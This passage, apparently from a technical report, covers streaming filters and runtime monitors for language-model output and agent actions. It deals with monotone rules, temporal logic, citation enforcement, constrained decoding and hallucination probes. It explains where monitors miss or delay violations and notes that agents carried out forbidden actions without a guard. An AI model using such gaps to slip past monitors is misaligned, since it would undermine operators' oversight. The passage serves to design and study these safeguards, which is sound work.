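Falcone and colleagues object that "undecided" covers cases that are worth telling apart. Their example is the requirement that either $p$ is always true or $q$ is eventually true. Suppose $q$ has not yet been true. A run in which $p$ has held throughout would meet the requirement if it stopped now, but a run in which $p$ has failed would not. The usual three-valued monitor returns "undecided" for both. They propose that the monitor also report whether the property is "currently" true or false.

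A text filter needs that extra information because the model may stop at any token. The table gives both parts of the verdict for Rule A, Rule B and the required warning as one answer grows.

| Newest text | Rule A | Rule B | Required warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| For patient 412905 | undecided, currently met | undecided, currently met | undecided, currently broken |
| 738 | violated | undecided, currently met | undecided, currently broken |
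| , the usual adult dose is 400 mg. | violated | undecided, currently broken | undecided, currently broken |
| [1] | violated | undecided, currently met | undecided, currently broken |
| Ask a pharmacist if unsure. | violated | undecided, currently met | satisfied |

In these terms, a rule is monotone exactly when the verdict "undecided, currently broken" never occurs.

Rule B is undecided in every row, and would remain so however long the answer became, because the model can always add the missing citations and can always state another dose without one. Bauer calls a property **monitorable** if, from every prefix, some continuation leads to a final verdict. Rule A is monitorable because a patient's number could always follow. The required warning is also monitorable, although it is a liveness property. Rule B is not monitorable, and it has the same form as Bauer's own example of such a property,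 which is that every request will eventually be answered.

Telling "violated" from "undecided" can be much harder than checking a finished text. For a monotone rule, the two tasks are the same, because no continuation can repair an unacceptable prefix. For other rules, the filter has to determine whether any continuation would be acceptable. Suppose an answer must open with a mathematical statement and then prove it in a formal logic. A program can check a finished proof line by line. But a prefix that contains only the statement can be completed acceptably exactly when the statement has a proof, and for standard logics no program can decide that for every statement.

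### The end of the text

Much of the classical theory assumes infinite runs, because systems such as servers are meant to keep going. A monitor on such a system can never be sure that a request will go unanswered, since the answer may still come. A model's response ends, and the complete text either belongs to $P$ or does not, so every violation is certain by then. For a filter, the violation must become certain before the reader has the text that causes it. A violation of Rule A becomes certain while the filter can still withhold the number's last digits. Under Rule B, an uncited dose becomes a certain violation only when the response ends, and by then a filter that releases each token at once has already released the dose.

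Rules on finite texts can also have dead ends, which are acceptable texts that cannot be extended without breaking the rule. A limit of 200 words allows a 200-word answer but nothing longer. Roşu gives a similar example, in which a client may activate an access key, use it at most once and then close it, after which nothing more is allowed. He calls a prefix-closed set persistent if every sequence in it can be extended to a longer one in the set, and shows that the persistent sets are the ones that correspond to safety properties of infinite runs. The word limit is not persistent, but it is monotone, so the theorem applies to it unchanged.

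A signal that the response has ended is of no use to a cutting filter, because by then the filter can withhold only the signal itself. Withholding it would help only if the recipient were a program that ignored the answer until the signal arrived, and such a program would in effect be holding the text back itself. Monitors with other powers can use the signal. Lujo Bauer and colleagues prove that, if every run signals its end, a monitor that can insert actions can enforce some non-safety properties.

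The theorem also depends on the assumption that the model may stop anywhere. If an operator could guarantee that no response ever ends between a dose and its citation, a filter could release " mg" at once and still be sound. Training a model to cite every dose isn't enough for this guarantee, since streams can end early for other reasons, including a cut by the filter itself. Suppose the model writes:

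"The usual adult dose is 400 mg for patient 412905738. [1]"

A filter designed on the assumption that a citation will follow releases the dose. A few tokens later, it must cut the stream at "738" to enforce Rule A. The reader then sees a dose without a citation, even though the model went on to provide one.

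## Which common rules stay broken once broken

An operator can usually find out whether a rule is monotone without set theory, by trying to repair a text that breaks it.

### The continuation test

One way to test whether a rule is monotone is to look for a text that breaks it but becomes acceptable when more text is added to the end. A single example shows that the rule is not monotone. The rule is monotone if no such text exists.

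Suppose every answer about tablets must tell the reader to keep them away from children. The answer "Take one tablet at night." breaks this rule, but adding "Keep the tablets away from children." repairs it, so the rule is not monotone. A 200-word limit is monotone, because adding text to an answer that is already too long can't make it shorter.

Failing to find a continuation that makes a rule-breaking text acceptable again proves little, because one might still exist. It is often easier to prove that a rule is monotone by asking whether deleting the end of an acceptable text could ever make it unacceptable. If it can't, the rule is prefix-closed and therefore monotone.

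The test has to cover every violation, because some rules can be broken both in ways that later text can repair and in ways that it can't. JSON, a notation for structured data, requires every opening bracket to have a matching closing one. The text `{"dose": 400` is not valid JSON but needs only a closing brace, while `{"dose": 400]` has the wrong closing bracket, which no added text can fix. A violation counts as repairable if any continuation would fix it, even one the model is unlikely to write.

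### Ten rules

The table applies the test to ten rules, each taken alone.

| Rule | Are violations permanent? | When is a violation certain? | What must the filter remember? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never print a given string | Yes | At the string's last character | How much of the string the latest characters match |
| Never disclose a secret, in any wording | Yes | When the text is enough to work out the secret | Every hint so far |
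| At most 200 words | Yes | At the start of word 201 | The number of words |
| At most three patients' names | Yes | At the end of a fourth name | The names used so far |
| At least two warnings | No | At the end of the response | The number of warnings, up to two |
| A required disclaimer | No | At the end of the response | Whether it has appeared |
| Valid JSON | Some are | At the first character that fits no valid document, otherwise at the end | The open brackets in order, and the position within the current item |
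| Average tone of at least 6 out of 10 | No | At the end of the response | The total score and the number of sentences |
| No self-contradiction | Yes, unless the rule accepts corrections | At the claim that conflicts with earlier ones | Every claim so far |
| Act only after approval | Yes | At the action | Which approvals are in force |

The answers for strings and names assume that, as under Rule A, a match counts even inside a longer string.

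A response can reveal a secret in pieces. *BARRED* (2026), a paper on training filters for custom policies, tests the rule "Never disclose the GPS coordinate locations of individual employees." A latitude alone doesn't locate anyone, and the longitude or the employee's name may follow several sentences later. The violation becomes certain only when the last piece appears, so the filter has to retain the earlier ones.

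A contradiction can also involve more than two claims. "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Cal" and "Cal is older than Ann" conflict only when taken together. The filter must therefore store all earlier claims, so its memory grows with the text. Many rules about the order of events need far less memory. *PrefixGuard* (2026) monitors agents, which are programs where a language model acts through software tools. It turns each of its handwritten safety rules into a state machine with two to four states. One is a "bad" state, which the machine enters exactly when no continuation can meet the rule and then never leaves.

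### Counts and averages

The number of words, names or warnings in a text can only grow as more is written. Once the count exceeds a maximum, it stays too high, so "at most" rules are monotone. "At least" rules are not, because later text may still reach the minimum. "Exactly three options" sets both a minimum and a maximum, so an answer with two options can still gain a third, but an answer with four has broken the rule for good.

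This reasoning works only for counts that cannot fall. The rule "at most two unanswered questions" is not monotone, because the model can raise a third question and then answer it.

An average can move in both directions. Suppose each sentence gets a tone score up to a maximum of $M$, and the average must be at least $\tau$, with $\tau < M$. After $n$ sentences with an average of $m < \tau$, adding $j$ sentences with the top score repairs the violation if

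$$\frac{nm + jM}{n+j} \ge \tau, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad j \ge \frac{n(\tau - m)}{M - \tau}.$$

A response can break a rule about its average score and later meet it. If sentences are scored from 0 to 10 and the average must be at least 6, a response whose first four sentences average 4 needs two perfect sentences to recover. A response whose first four sentences average 7 falls to 5.6 if the next one scores 0. A length limit can make a violation certain before the response ends. If the response can have only five sentences and the first four average 4, the final average can be at most 5.2, so the filter can stop after the fourth.

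An operator can replace an "at least" rule with one that stays broken once broken by tying the requirement to a particular event. For example, "at least two warnings" becomes "no dose before two warnings", which is broken as soon as a dose appears too early. Unlike the original, this rule forbids an answer that gives the dose before the warnings, and it allows an answer with neither. *VIGIL* (2026), a paper on enforcing the written instructions that come with agents' skills, includes a rule of this form, which requires certain output files to pass validation before the agent hands them over. Similarly, an operator who wants a disclaimer can require that no other text come before it, so that the filter can check compliance within the first few words.

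### Combining rules with "and", "or", "not" and "if"

Joining monotone rules with "or" gives a monotone rule, just as the previous section noted for "and". If a text meets at least one of two monotone rules, every prefix meets that same rule, and so meets the combination. Under "at most 100 words or no brand names", an answer that names a brand in its tenth word is still acceptable. It breaks the combined rule only if it reaches word 101, because it has then broken both parts. The filter must therefore keep track of which parts are already broken.

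The negation of a monotone rule is never monotone, except for the two trivial rules that allow every text or none. For example, the negation of "at most two brand names" is "at least three brand names", which a text can break at first and meet later. Suppose a rule and its negation were both monotone. The empty text must break one of them. Since every text starts with the empty text, every text breaks that rule and meets the other, so the two rules are the trivial ones.

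Conditional rules need more care because small changes in wording matter:

- "If X appears, Y must appear" is usually not monotone. A text with X and no Y breaks the rule, and adding Y repairs it.
- "If X appears, Y must not appear" is monotone. It means "no X or no Y", which joins two bans with "or". Frost's rule against "color" and "shape" in the same response has this form.
- "Y may appear only after X" is monotone, because an X that comes later does not change the order.

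The first of these corresponds to a formula that Bollig classifies as neither a safety property nor a co-safety property. A co-safety property is one that every acceptable run permanently satisfies after finitely many steps. The rule is still monitorable, because it is permanently met once Y appears. Another rule in *BARRED* requires a fixed redirect message if a user repeats or rephrases the same message three times. If the redirect may come anywhere in the reply, the filter cannot confirm a violation until the reply ends.

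### What the reader learned and what the finished text says

People disagree about whether later text can make up for a harmful passage, often because they have different rules in mind. A **disclosure rule** applies to what the reader has received at any point, while a **whole-text rule** applies to what the finished text says as a whole.

A rule against disclosing working instructions for making a poison is monotone, because the reader still has the instructions whatever the model writes next. If the model adds, "I should not have told you that. Please disregard it," the retraction changes what the text recommends but doesn't undo the disclosure. Presenting the instructions as a quotation makes no difference, since they work just as well when quoted.

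A disclosure rule for streamed text should forbid any text that gives the reader the secret at some point, even if later text makes the disclosure worthless. If a model writes "The PIN is 4417" and then presents the other 9,999 four-digit numbers in the same way, someone who receives the finished list all at once learns nothing. But someone reading the stream has 4417 on its own for a while and can use it before the other numbers arrive. This rule is monotone by definition, because later text can't change the fact that the reader had the secret.

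A later sentence can correct a false one. An answer may begin, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Many people believe this, but it is wrong." If the rule is that the answer must not leave a false impression, the second sentence repairs the violation, because this is a whole-text rule. A history answer can also print a hateful slogan and then explain who used it and why its claims were false. The explanation can make the text acceptable under a rule against promoting hatred, but the violation is permanent if the operator bans the slogan itself because reading it is hurtful in any context. The first rule may suit a tool for historians and the second a product for children, so the operator has to decide between them before choosing a filter.

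Any whole-text rule $P$ has a monotone version that requires the text to be acceptable at every point:

$$P' = \{\, w \in P : \text{every prefix of } w \text{ is in } P \,\}.$$

This is the least restrictive monotone rule that still guarantees $P$, because any monotone rule that guarantees $P$ can allow only texts whose prefixes all satisfy $P$. How much it restricts the model depends on $P$. For Rule B, which requires citations, it effectively bans doses. For a rule against false statements, the model can often comply by putting the denial first, as in "It is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon."

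The answer also depends on how much text counts as one step. "Every reply must contain a disclaimer" is not monotone if each step is a token, because the disclaimer may still come later in the reply. If each step is a complete reply, a reply without a disclaimer is a permanent violation. The conversation monitor that Li and colleagues built treats each whole turn as a step. It reads the full reply before deciding whether the reply gives substantive harmful help, so a rebuttal later in the reply can still count.

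### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Terms such as "until" and "after" are often ambiguous in ordinary language. Several recent systems therefore state rules for language models in **temporal logic**, a notation for the order of events. A formula applies to a sequence of steps, which may be sentences, turns or actions, and combines simple facts about each step with operators. The future operators are:

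- $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("always"): $p$ holds at this step and every later one.
- $\mathbf{F}\,p$ ("eventually"): $p$ holds at this step or some later one.
- $\mathbf{X}\,p$ ("next"): there is a next step, and $p$ holds there.
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ ("until"): $q$ holds now or later, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

There are matching operators for the past:

- $\mathbf{Y}\,p$ ("previous"): $p$ held at the step before.
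- $\mathbf{O}\,p$ ("once"): $p$ holds now or held at some earlier step.
- $p\,\mathbf{S}\,q$ ("since"): $q$ holds now or held earlier, and $p$ has held at every step after that.

The symbols $\neg$ and $\to$ mean "not" and "if ... then".

| Formula | Meaning | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}\,\neg p$ | $p$ never happens | Yes |
| $\mathbf{F}\,p$ | $p$ happens at least once | No |
| $\mathbf{G}(p \to \mathbf{F}\,q)$ | Whenever $p$ happens, $q$ happens then or later | No |
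| $\neg p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ | $q$ happens, and $p$ does not happen before it | No |
| $\mathbf{G}(p \to \mathbf{O}\,q)$ | $p$ happens only if $q$ has happened | Yes |
| $\mathbf{G}(p \to (\neg r\,\mathbf{S}\,q))$ | $p$ happens only if $q$ has happened and $r$ has not happened since | Yes |

The last two formulas are monotone because each requires a condition that uses only past operators to hold at every step. Whether such a condition holds at step 5 depends only on steps 1 to 5, so deleting step 6 cannot change the result. Every prefix of an acceptable sequence is therefore acceptable. This is not guaranteed if the condition only has to hold at the end. For example, "the last action was to save the file" can change from true to false and back as new actions are added.

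*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives an example of a customer service rule, "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." The formula $\mathbf{G}(\text{ship} \to \mathbf{O}\,\text{paid})$ expresses the intended rule and is monotone. The more obvious translation, $\neg \text{ship}\,\mathbf{U}\,\text{paid}$, also requires that a payment take place, so a customer who asks about opening hours and leaves would break it.

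Bollig lists $\mathbf{X}\,p$ ("next $p$") as a safety property for infinite runs, where a next step always exists. But on finite texts, under the definition above, a text of one step breaks the rule and a second step can repair it.

Approval rules need the "since" operator because an approval can stop being valid. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. It uses the operators "previous", "once" and "since" for rules such as reading a record before changing it. Approvals can expire, and the customer can revoke them. Each covers one exact action and works only once. If the agent acts without a valid approval, getting one afterwards does not repair the violation, and revoking an approval later does not make an action it permitted a violation.

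Sankar and colleagues tested the guard with five language models on simulated customer-service tasks. It stopped 1,702 actions, including 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the guard and none with it. The second result is unsurprising because the guard's own rules define what counts as forbidden. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals to the agent. The researchers do not consider this change significant.

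The rule language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can express both monotone and non-monotone rules. `Before` requires one action to precede another, and `Forall` restricts every action of a given type. Both are monotone when they depend only on the record so far. `After` requires a later action, such as closing a file after opening it, and `Exists` requires an action to occur at least once, so neither is monotone. When the model tries to finish, the system adds an end marker to the record and checks the rules again. If required actions may still be missing, it ends the session with an error.

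One test case shows why the sequence of steps matters. A customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. An agent running under another safety system looked up the order and disclosed its details before confirming the customer's identity. Even if she had proved her identity a minute later, the disclosure would still have broken the rule.

Alamdari and colleagues partly automate the continuation test. After each step, their monitor rewrites the formula to state what the remaining steps must satisfy. For example, if a rule requires something to be picked up and later put down, the formula becomes "eventually put down" once the pickup has happened. If the formula becomes "false", no continuation can meet the rule, and the monitor reports a violation.

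This method can miss some permanent violations. Suppose every open file must eventually be closed, and no file may be closed after logout. If the user logs out with a file open, the remaining formula is "eventually close, and never close", which no continuation can satisfy. But the formula stays the same at each step in which no file is closed, so the monitor keeps reporting "undecided" and reports a violation only if someone closes a file. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap and cite a view that such cases are rare in practice.

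Errors in reading the text are a more common problem. A person or program has to decide whether a sentence confirms a payment, and Alamdari and colleagues' proof that their monitor is correct assumes these labels are perfect. If a label is wrong, a monitor checking a monotone rule can report a permanent violation that never happened. They therefore also offer a version that resets after each violation and continues checking, which lets them count how often an agent breaks a rule.

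Small language models that only labelled events for the monitor matched or exceeded much larger models that judged the whole record directly. The larger models' accuracy fell as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. However, the correct answers in this comparison came from the same monitor with perfect labels, so the experiment does not measure whether the formulas expressed what their writers intended.

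Such translation errors can be common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark in which language models translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the original meaning. Planning languages differ from temporal logic, so these figures may not carry over. An operator can also use the continuation test to check a formula. For the shipping rule, the operator writes one conversation in which nobody pays and nothing ships, and another in which payment arrives after shipping. The intended rule forbids only the second, but the formula $\neg \text{ship}\,\mathbf{U}\,\text{paid}$ rejects both.

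## Citation and grounding rules that later text can satisfy

Operators who give an assistant reference documents often require its answers to be grounded, meaning supported by those documents. This requirement can mean any of several rules, and later text can repair violations of only some of them.

### Four rules behind one requirement

Suppose the medical assistant has six documents, and document 1 gives the usual adult dose as 400 mg. "The answer must be grounded" could then mean any of these rules.

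| Rule | What it requires | Are violations permanent? | When is a violation certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Every citation names one of the six documents | Yes | At the citation's closing bracket |
| Coverage | Every claim has a citation by the end of the answer | No | At the end of the response |
| Support | The document cited for a claim backs that claim | Depends on the wording | At the end of the sentence or of the response |
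| Grounding | Every claim has backing somewhere in the documents, cited or not | Only if the documents are fixed and corrections don't count | At the end of the sentence or of the response |

An answer that cites "[7]" when there is no seventh document permanently breaks the existence rule, because later text can't remove the citation or create the document. The coverage rule extends Rule B from doses to all claims.

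"The usual adult dose is 400 mg [2]" violates the support rule if document 2 contains nothing about doses. If each claim needs only one supporting citation, adding a supporting citation such as "[1]" repairs the violation. If every citation has to support its claim, another citation doesn't help, but the filter should still wait for the end of the sentence because the remaining words can narrow the claim. For example, "Ibuprofen is safe [3]" may go beyond what document 3 supports, but adding "for most adults" may fix that.

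An answer can meet some of these rules and break others. "The usual adult dose is 4,000 mg. [1]" meets the existence and coverage rules but contradicts the document it cites. An answer with no citations can meet the grounding rule.

### Corrections and new documents

Suppose the assistant writes, "The usual adult dose is 500 mg. [1]", and a few sentences later adds, "Correction: document 1 gives 400 mg, not 500 mg. [1]" The correction fixes the violation under a whole-text rule, but not under a disclosure rule that forbids ever showing a patient a wrong dose.

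Some assistants search for documents while they write. The verdict then depends on the text and the set $D_t$ of documents retrieved by step $t$. The assistant might write, "Grapefruit juice does not affect this drug," before any of its documents mention grapefruit, and then retrieve one that confirms the claim. As long as the assistant never removes documents from $D_t$, a new document can make "some document supports the claim" true but not false, and "no document contradicts the claim" false but not true. If the operator requires both, a claim can fail at first for lack of support, pass when a supporting document arrives, and fail permanently when another document contradicts it.

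The operator can make the rule monotone by requiring support from documents the assistant retrieved before it made the claim, so that later documents cannot change the verdict. But this version rejects answers in which the assistant states something from memory and then looks up the evidence, even if the evidence confirms it.

A claim can also lose its support. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu et al., 2026) tracks this in long conversations, where earlier statements, rather than documents, support a claim. A language model converts each message into operations such as "observe", "support" and "revise". A conventional program uses these to update a map of which claims rest on which others and which are still in good standing. A new statement counts as grounded only if everything it rests on, directly or indirectly, is still in good standing.

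In one test conversation, a team chooses a design for shared document editing based on three assumptions, one of which later turns out to be wrong. The program must then flag the design decision but leave a separate decision about access control alone. He and colleagues prove that the program finds exactly the claims that depend on a withdrawn one, provided the map records the dependencies correctly. They also tested the method on a benchmark that replaces 35–40% of its facts along the way and asks for the current values. Accuracy on simple questions rose from 0.46–0.95, depending on the model, to 0.94–0.98. The benchmark supplied its updates in structured form for those runs, so the figures don't include errors in reading ordinary text.

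### Stopping at an uncited dose, or waiting for the citation

A filter that stops at the first uncited dose truncates properly cited answers. In "Adults take 400 mg, children over twelve 200 mg and younger children 100 mg. [1]", one citation covers the whole sentence. The filter stops at the first " mg", so the reader loses the other two doses and the source for all three.

If the filter instead releases the doses and waits for the citations, the reader depends on the model to supply them, and models sometimes don't. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* that the models they tested tended to omit citations when answering yes/no questions. If a model omits the citation for 2% of its doses, independently each time, an answer with ten doses has an 18% chance of including at least one uncited dose.

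An operator can reduce this uncertainty by changing the rule or by controlling how the model generates text. Three common ways are to set a deadline for the citation, fix the order of source and claim, and prevent the model from ending the response too early.

### A citation before the sentence ends

A citation rule can set a deadline by requiring each dose to be cited before its sentence ends. The filter can then confirm a violation at the full stop instead of at the end of the response. This rule is monotone because later text cannot add a citation to a sentence that has already ended.

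The deadline excludes some acceptable citation styles. The reply "The usual adult dose is 400 mg. [1]" breaks the new rule because its citation follows the full stop, so the model has to write "The usual adult dose is 400 mg [1]." An operator who prefers citations after the full stop can move the deadline to the first word of the next sentence. But the last sentence of an answer has no next sentence, so the filter also needs a check at the end of the text to catch an uncited dose there.

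A similar gap remains when the citation is due by the end of the sentence. "The usual adult dose is 400 mg" meets the rule because the sentence is unfinished, so if the connection drops there, the reader is left with an uncited dose. To prevent this, the filter has to hold back each sentence until it is complete, which delays the output slightly.

A model can also postpone the deadline by never ending the sentence. citeformer is a software library that controls how models cite. According to its documentation page *Guarantees*, when the operator requires citations, the library limits each sentence to 240 characters by default so that small models don't get stuck. It cuts longer sentences off in the middle of a clause and places the citation at the cut. The operator can raise or remove the limit.

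### The source before the claim

Under an ordering rule, the citation has to come first, as in "According to [1], the usual adult dose is 400 mg." In the temporal logic of the previous section, the rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{dose} \to \mathbf{Y}(\neg\,\text{dose}\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{citation})\big).$$

A dose may appear only if a citation has appeared since the previous dose. This condition depends only on earlier text, so the rule is monotone, and a filter can enforce it without delaying any output. The rule allows the model to stop straight after a citation, which leaves the reader with a source but no claim. A check that the source supports the claim can also start as soon as the claim is complete, because the citation has already identified the document to compare it with.

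The drawback is that the model has to choose a source before it writes the claim. If a different document turns out to contain the dose, the model has to cite again or attribute the dose to the wrong document. The model may also choose sources poorly. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with five documents each on average, Yeginbergen and colleagues found that 81.8% of citations went to the first two documents. Their models wrote the claim before the citation. If a model with the same bias had to cite first, the bias could also affect which claims it makes.

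The rule also makes the writing repetitive. If an answer lists three doses from one document, the model has to cite that document three times. If a conclusion draws on several documents, the model has to name them all before stating it.

### No end until every dose has a citation

A model ends its response by generating a special end-of-text token. The software that picks the tokens can enforce Rule B by giving this one a probability of zero until every dose has a citation. The model then has to keep writing until the citations are complete, but it can place them anywhere in the response.

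Unlike a deadline or an ordering rule, this method doesn't make a violation certain any earlier, so a dose can remain uncited for hundreds of tokens while the reader is using it. A length limit, a dropped connection or another filter can still stop the response between a dose and its citation, so the theorem on immediate release still applies.

A model that is prevented from ending its response may add filler or cite any document that lets it finish. The operator also needs control over token selection, which a filter that only receives tokens after they are chosen doesn't have.

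### Constrained decoding

Blocking the end-of-text token is a simple case of **constrained decoding**, in which software restricts the tokens a model may choose at each step. The software allows a token only if the resulting prefix can still be completed into a response that follows the rules. This makes the model write something else where a filter for released text could only reject what it had written.

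Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, present a system that does this for computer programs and mathematical expressions. In their introductory example, the model has to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and it has so far written "1+2". As it stands, this text breaks the rule, because 2 is even and the total is 3. To decide whether the prefix is completable, the system takes four steps:

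1. It lists the ways of reading the prefix. The "2" may be a complete number or the beginning of a longer one, such as 21.
2. It represents all the sums that can begin this way. There are infinitely many, but they follow a repeating pattern that has a finite description.
3. It removes the sums that break the rule. Those with an even number go first, including every sum in which "2" is a complete number. Those with an odd total go next.
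4. It checks whether any sums remain. One is 1+221, so the prefix is completable.

The system repeats this test for each possible next token. It forbids "+", because the 2 would then be a complete even number in every continuation. It allows another "2", because "1+22" can still become "1+221". It also forbids the end-of-text token, because "1+2" itself breaks the rule.

The general algorithm checks each finished text directly against the rule before accepting it, so every text it returns meets the rule, even if the test for completable prefixes is sometimes wrong. But if the test rejects completable prefixes, the model loses some acceptable answers, and if it accepts prefixes that can't be completed, the model can reach a point where no acceptable answer is possible.

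Such mistakes are sometimes unavoidable because no exact test exists for some rules, as with the formal proofs mentioned earlier. In one application, Nagy and colleagues require programs in a subset of TypeScript, a programming language, to combine only compatible types of data. No exact test exists for that rule either, so their test may let some bad prefixes through.

This matters on a stream because the system escapes a dead end by going back and trying other tokens. If the test is exact, the system only ever discards the token it is considering, so it can release each accepted token immediately. An inexact test may force it to discard several accepted tokens, which it can't do once the reader has them.

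Under Rule B alone, constrained decoding does nothing beyond blocking the end-of-text token. After "The usual adult dose is 400 mg", the model may write any other token, since a citation can always follow later. The sentence deadline and the existence rule add more restrictions. After " mg", the software forbids the full stop but allows " daily" or an opening bracket. After "[", the model may choose a digit from 1 to 6 but not 7, and after "1" it may only close the bracket, since there is no document 10 or 12.

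A length limit can still leave a dose without its citation. To prevent this, the software must treat the limit as part of the rule and keep the model from completing a dose when too few tokens remain for the citation. It can't do the same for a dropped connection, because it doesn't know when one will occur.

### Real citations that don't support the claim

Constrained decoding can guarantee that a citation has the right form and names an existing document. The developers of the citeformer library tested this by telling a model to cite documents 7 and 8 when there were only six. The model always cited the missing documents without the library but never did with it, because citeformer gave the tokens for non-existent sources a probability of zero.

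The library uses a second model to judge whether the claim follows from the cited document, but only after the text is written. It doesn't enforce this during writing, and it doesn't check whether the document itself is correct. If the operator requires citations and a search returns only irrelevant documents, the model has to cite one of them.

Forcing a citation can make the choice of source worse. Suppose a model starts 90% of its answers with "Doctors usually advise" and 10% with "The leaflet says". It adds a citation to only 1% of the first group but to all of the second, so about 92% of the answers with a citation start with "The leaflet says". Software that blocks only the tokens that would make a citation impossible still starts 90% of answers with "Doctors usually advise", because a citation can follow that opening. It then forces a citation where the model would rarely have written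 one, and the model's probabilities may be a poor guide to which document fits.

This distortion arises because most systems check whether each token is allowed but not how likely it is to lead to an acceptable ending. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) offers a method that addresses the distortion and guarantees the output meets the constraint when generation ends. Another remedy is to train the model for the constraint. On three tasks and three model sizes, the training method in *GrammarRL* (2026) improved constrained output by 9.8 points on average when the model always took the most likely allowed token. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, so it doesn't directly measure how much constraints degrade output.

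An exact quotation gives the reader more to check than a document number. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) explains that a grammar fixed in advance cannot require a model to reproduce its input. To enforce exact quotation, the software therefore has to build the constraint from the documents supplied with each request.

Yeginbergen and colleagues use a state machine that tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document's identifier or a quotation. During a quotation, the model may choose only tokens that continue a passage in the cited document. If it gets stuck, it restarts the answer, up to three times, with more randomness each time. If it still fails, the system discards the output. An operator who streamed the answer token by token would therefore risk showing the reader text that the system later abandons.

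They compared this method with two others. One only asked the model for exact quotations. The other let the model write freely, then replaced each inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for how well the quotations matched the passages marked as evidence in three sets of questions.

| Questions | Model | Prompt only | Constrained | Corrected afterwards |
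|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (general) | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| ASQA (general) | Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Gemma-3-12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| ExpertQA (32 fields) | Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| ExpertQA (32 fields) | Gemma-3-12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Constraints improved the score in five of the six cases, but even quotations guaranteed to be word-for-word often came from the wrong passage. A quotation with a low score can still support the claim, because an unmarked passage may support it too. Correcting quotations afterwards gave the best score in five cases. That method has to wait for each quotation to end, so a streaming filter using it would have to hold quotations back.

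### Judging claims during generation

A filter needs a learned model to check whether a document supports a claim, because it has to compare their meanings. Much of the research on doing this during generation focuses on detecting hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find made-up names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes them. To create training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label such details in long answers as supported or not. Their simplest detector, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations at each token and turns it into a probability. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations.

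On long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe achieved an AUC of 0.87. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen made-up detail higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It takes more computation than the linear probe and achieved 0.71. A probe combined with small trainable additions to the model achieved 0.90.

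These results are too weak for a filter that cuts the stream at the first alarm. At a setting that flags 10% of supported details, the best probe found 72% of the made-up ones and the linear probe found 65%. If false alarms were independent, a correct answer with 20 supported details would trigger at least one alarm 88% of the time. In a test on short questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" whenever any token scored too high. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, they had to give up about half of the correct answers.

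The scores also don't show how late an error is detected. Each detail counts as detected if any of its tokens scores high enough, and often only the last token reveals the error. In "born in 2002", for example, the mistake may be only in the final "02". A filter that releases every token immediately will already have sent "born in 20". The labels also contain errors. In a test with 904 deliberately inserted mistakes, the labelling method found 81% and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

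More importantly for grounding, the detectors compare details with general knowledge and are not designed to catch contradictions of supplied documents. They can also miss a false connection between real things, such as a correct dose attached to the wrong drug. Obeso and colleagues mention that CH-Wang and colleagues had earlier trained token-level probes on summaries and other tasks with a source text, which is closer to the check a grounding rule requires. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) finds that internal activations partly separate grounded from hallucinated answers, and proposes scoring the risk before the model selects each token.

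A detector can also be a separate model that reads the text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters on mathematical answers. On answers with errors, the detectors reached F1 scores between about 60 and 69 for identifying the incorrect tokens, measured against labels by GPT-5 and o3. The largest detector wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the tokens in correct answers to one set of problems. At that rate, a correct 300-token answer would get about four false flags, and one is enough to make a cutting filter stop. Min and colleagues designed the detectors mainly to check finished answers, so these scores don't measure how well they would judge an unfinished one.

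Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish between an error in the newest step and a hallucinated state in the reasoning so far. A correct step may still rely on an earlier false premise, and the reasoning may recover if a later step corrects the error. In their data from a Llama model, 39% of steps introduced an error, but the reasoning was in a hallucinated state at 59% of steps. They therefore use a separate probe to detect each. They claim more than 87% accuracy for both probes in their summary, but in their detailed results the single-step probe's accuracy was 80%, 79% and 93% on three models.

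Early errors were the hardest to find. On the Llama model, the probes caught about a third of the errors in the first part of the reasoning and more than 80% in the last part. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller number of early errors and partly to weaker evidence. In a streaming filter, the detector would therefore be least reliable on the text the reader receives first.

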